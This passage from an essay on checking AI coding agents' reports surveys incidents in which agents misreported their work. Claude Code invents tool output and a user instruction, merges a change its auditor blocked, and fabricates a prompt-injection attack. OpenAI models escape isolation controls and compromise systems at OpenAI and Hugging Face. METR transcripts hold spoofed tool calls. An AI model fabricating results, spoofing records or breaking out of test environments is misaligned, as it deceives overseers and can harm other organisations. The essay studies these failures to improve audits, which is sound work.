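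The developer then changed GZA so that it commits any existing work when a task fails and tells a resumed agent to compare the branch with the checklist before continuing. GZA now also keeps old worktrees and gives each attempt its own identifier, because the resumed run had overwritten the first run's logs. These changes should make the next failure easier to investigate, but the comparison is still left to the agent. A script that rejects an unchanged branch would be more reliable. Now that GZA commits unfinished work, a later agent could mistake it for finished code unless the commit is clearly labelled.

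### Eight accurate reports

In *The AI agent that deleted 474 of my files was right*, also a single first-hand account, a developer sent eight agents to convert eight repositories to the same file format. All eight accurately reported success. But none updated the project's shared tracking document, because each assumed that the others might be editing it. The developer noticed that the document was out of date only after reading the eight reports together.

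Auditing each agent separately would not have caught this, because none of them was responsible for the shared document. To avoid the problem, a parent agent could update the document itself after all its subagents have finished, then compare it with the repositories.

The same developer describes a check that found nothing wrong. Another agent had reported deleting 474 files from a folder of notes. The developer counted the deletions in the commit, opened four files that the agent said it had kept, and compared eight rows of a new spreadsheet with the original notes.

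The count covered every deletion, but the spreadsheet check covered only eight rows. Even if 31% of the rows were wrong, eight chosen at random would all be correct about one time in twenty. The developer runs checks like these only on risky work, such as deleting files or merging records, and reads other reports only to see whether they are plausible.

Old records can mislead an agent just as a fresh report can. A developer returned to a project after a month and found a note saying that fourteen repositories still needed conversion. A two-minute check showed that some of them had since been emptied and that the list was missing several new ones. The note had been correct when the project paused, so checking whether its author was honest would not have caught the error.

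### Output that no tool returned

yurukusa (2026), in *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?*, summarizes problems that users reported to Anthropic on GitHub. In issue 63538, a user reported that the model had invented tool output, and even an instruction from the user, after Claude Code cancelled part of a batch of parallel tool calls. Issue 63884 describes the model giving results before parallel tasks had finished. Each issue began as a single user's account. By 3 June 2026 they had 15 and 11 reactions from other users, but a reaction doesn't mean that someone had reproduced the problem.

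When one tool call in a batch fails, Claude Code can cancel the others, and their results come back empty or marked as cancelled. According to yurukusa, the model sometimes replaces the missing results with the output it expected. The calls may not have involved subagents, but a parent agent that starts several subagents at once also has to handle missing and late results.

An audit that checks each claimed result against the log should catch this failure fairly easily, because the cancelled call has no output to match. The accounts that yurukusa summarizes include no mention of such a check before the model answered. yurukusa recommends running the command again on its own and offers free scripts that flag unsupported claims, but doesn't report how many false claims the scripts catch or how often they raise false alarms. yurukusa also sells a handbook on the problem, so it has an interest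 in drawing attention to it.

Real output can also mislead later agents. When a session grows long, Claude Code compresses it into a summary that later sessions use. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents cases in which a command timed out after printing part of its output, and the summary recorded that partial output as a confirmed result. Later sessions relied on it without rerunning the command. The interrupted commands had returned exit status 143, which indicates that something stopped the program. If the summary had included that status, a simple rule could have rejected the result.

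### An attack that never happened

An agent can also report a problem that doesn't exist. *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh*t Up*, by therealjhuber, is a single account of a night in May 2026 when two agents were working on an app. Claude Code wrote changes and Codex audited them. Most changes merged automatically if they passed, and therealjhuber approved the risky ones.

First, the agents' review process failed. Codex found a real fault in one change and blocked it, but Claude had sent the merge command in the same batch as the command to read the verdict, so the change merged before Claude saw the verdict. Nothing outside the agent prevented it from merging a blocked change.

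A few minutes later, Claude drafted a description of the follow-up change, writing that it had found a prompt injection in a file, had not acted on it, and had verified that the real file was clean. There had been no injection. Claude searched for one, found nothing, and withdrew the claim before publishing it.

Twelve minutes after withdrawing the claim, Claude told therealjhuber that the same attack was in a different file and asked what to do. therealjhuber chose to investigate, then asked whether the attack was real. Claude searched the audit files, found no match and admitted that it had made the attack up. It was then told to write a handover document with no invented details, but it invented the output of a command and caught the mistake on rereading.

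Codex's audit did not protect against these claims because it examined the code, not Claude's statements about events in the session. therealjhuber now recommends asking for the command and its output whenever an agent reports an event. A harness could apply the same rule when a subagent reports an attack, by asking for the suspicious text and searching the tool-call record for it.

The case shows that not every report of trouble can be trusted. The admissions of unfinished work in *AgentSWE* were more reliable, but those agents were describing the limits of their own work. A parent agent that believes an invented attack could abandon good work or, as happened here, ask a person to make a decision about a problem that doesn't exist.

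Claude, the agent that invented the attack, wrote much of the account and extracted the quotations from its transcript, so readers partly depend on it for accuracy. The part about the false question is more reliable because therealjhuber saw the question and answered it.

### Records and auditors in the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in July 2026 its models circumvented controls meant to isolate them during security tests and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. In these cases the transcript misrepresented what had run, though all the spoofing it found was small in scale. Records that an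 agent can write to are therefore weak evidence of what the agent did.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An alert can count as a successful detection in a test of the monitor, but it doesn't prevent harm if nobody responds.

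METR, which evaluates AI models, also had to delegate much of its own investigation because the transcripts were too long for its small team to read. It used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to search and summarize them, and these agents often directed several layers of subagents. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR says some errors went unnoticed for some time.

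The investigators checked samples of the work by hand, but the agents had produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and both the analysis and the transcripts were hard to interpret. METR expects that it missed other errors. The real number is probably higher than 96, because that count came from an automated search that overlooked several cases the investigators found by other means. METR does not say which errors came from subagents and which from the agents above them. Its account still shows that an audit by agents can produce false reports, and that a larger audit leaves people with more to check.

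### What incident reports leave out

These incidents became public because somebody discovered a fault, connected it to an agent and wrote about it. Many faults are probably never reported. The oversized database went unnoticed until a bill arrived six months later, and other faults may never leave such an obvious sign. Published incidents therefore overrepresent faults that are easy to notice once they cause trouble.

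Successful catches are even less likely to be published. If a script rejects an empty branch and the agent redoes the work, the developer has little reason to write about it. The check on the 474 deletions and an earlier Codex audit mentioned by therealjhuber are exceptions. The audit caught six bugs that another review had missed, but therealjhuber doesn't say how many bugs Codex missed in its other audits, so the example doesn't provide a catch rate.

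The number of incidents also reveals little without the number of tasks that agents attempted. Suppose two teams both receive faulty work in 5% of delegated tasks:

| | Team with a check | Team without a check |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated tasks | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Faulty results | 500 | 50 |
| Faults caught | 450 | 0 |
| Faults that get through | 50 | 50 |

Both teams report 50 failures, although one has a check that catches 90% of faults and the other has no check. A reader who saw only the incident reports could easily conclude that the check was useless.

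The same problem affects trends. In Al Hasan and Biswas's collection, the monthly count of failure labels rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July. Agents may have become less reliable, but developers may also have used them more or reported problems more often. Al Hasan and Biswas warn that their data can't show how likely failure is for any kind of task. The random sample of SWE-chat sessions discussed earlier can be used to estimate a rate because it includes reports that nobody complained about.

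A few tools, including Claude Code, account for many of the GitHub incidents, which Al Hasan and Biswas attribute to the tools' popularity and busy issue trackers. Failures inside companies are probably underrepresented. The researchers' filters also favoured well-documented cases and may have dropped real failures that users described only briefly.

Incident reports are more useful as a source of test cases. A team could recreate the empty branch, the cancelled tool call and the false claim to have undone a change, then see which of its checks flag them. This would measure recall on those failures. To measure false alarms, the team would also have to include sound results, which incident collections almost never contain.
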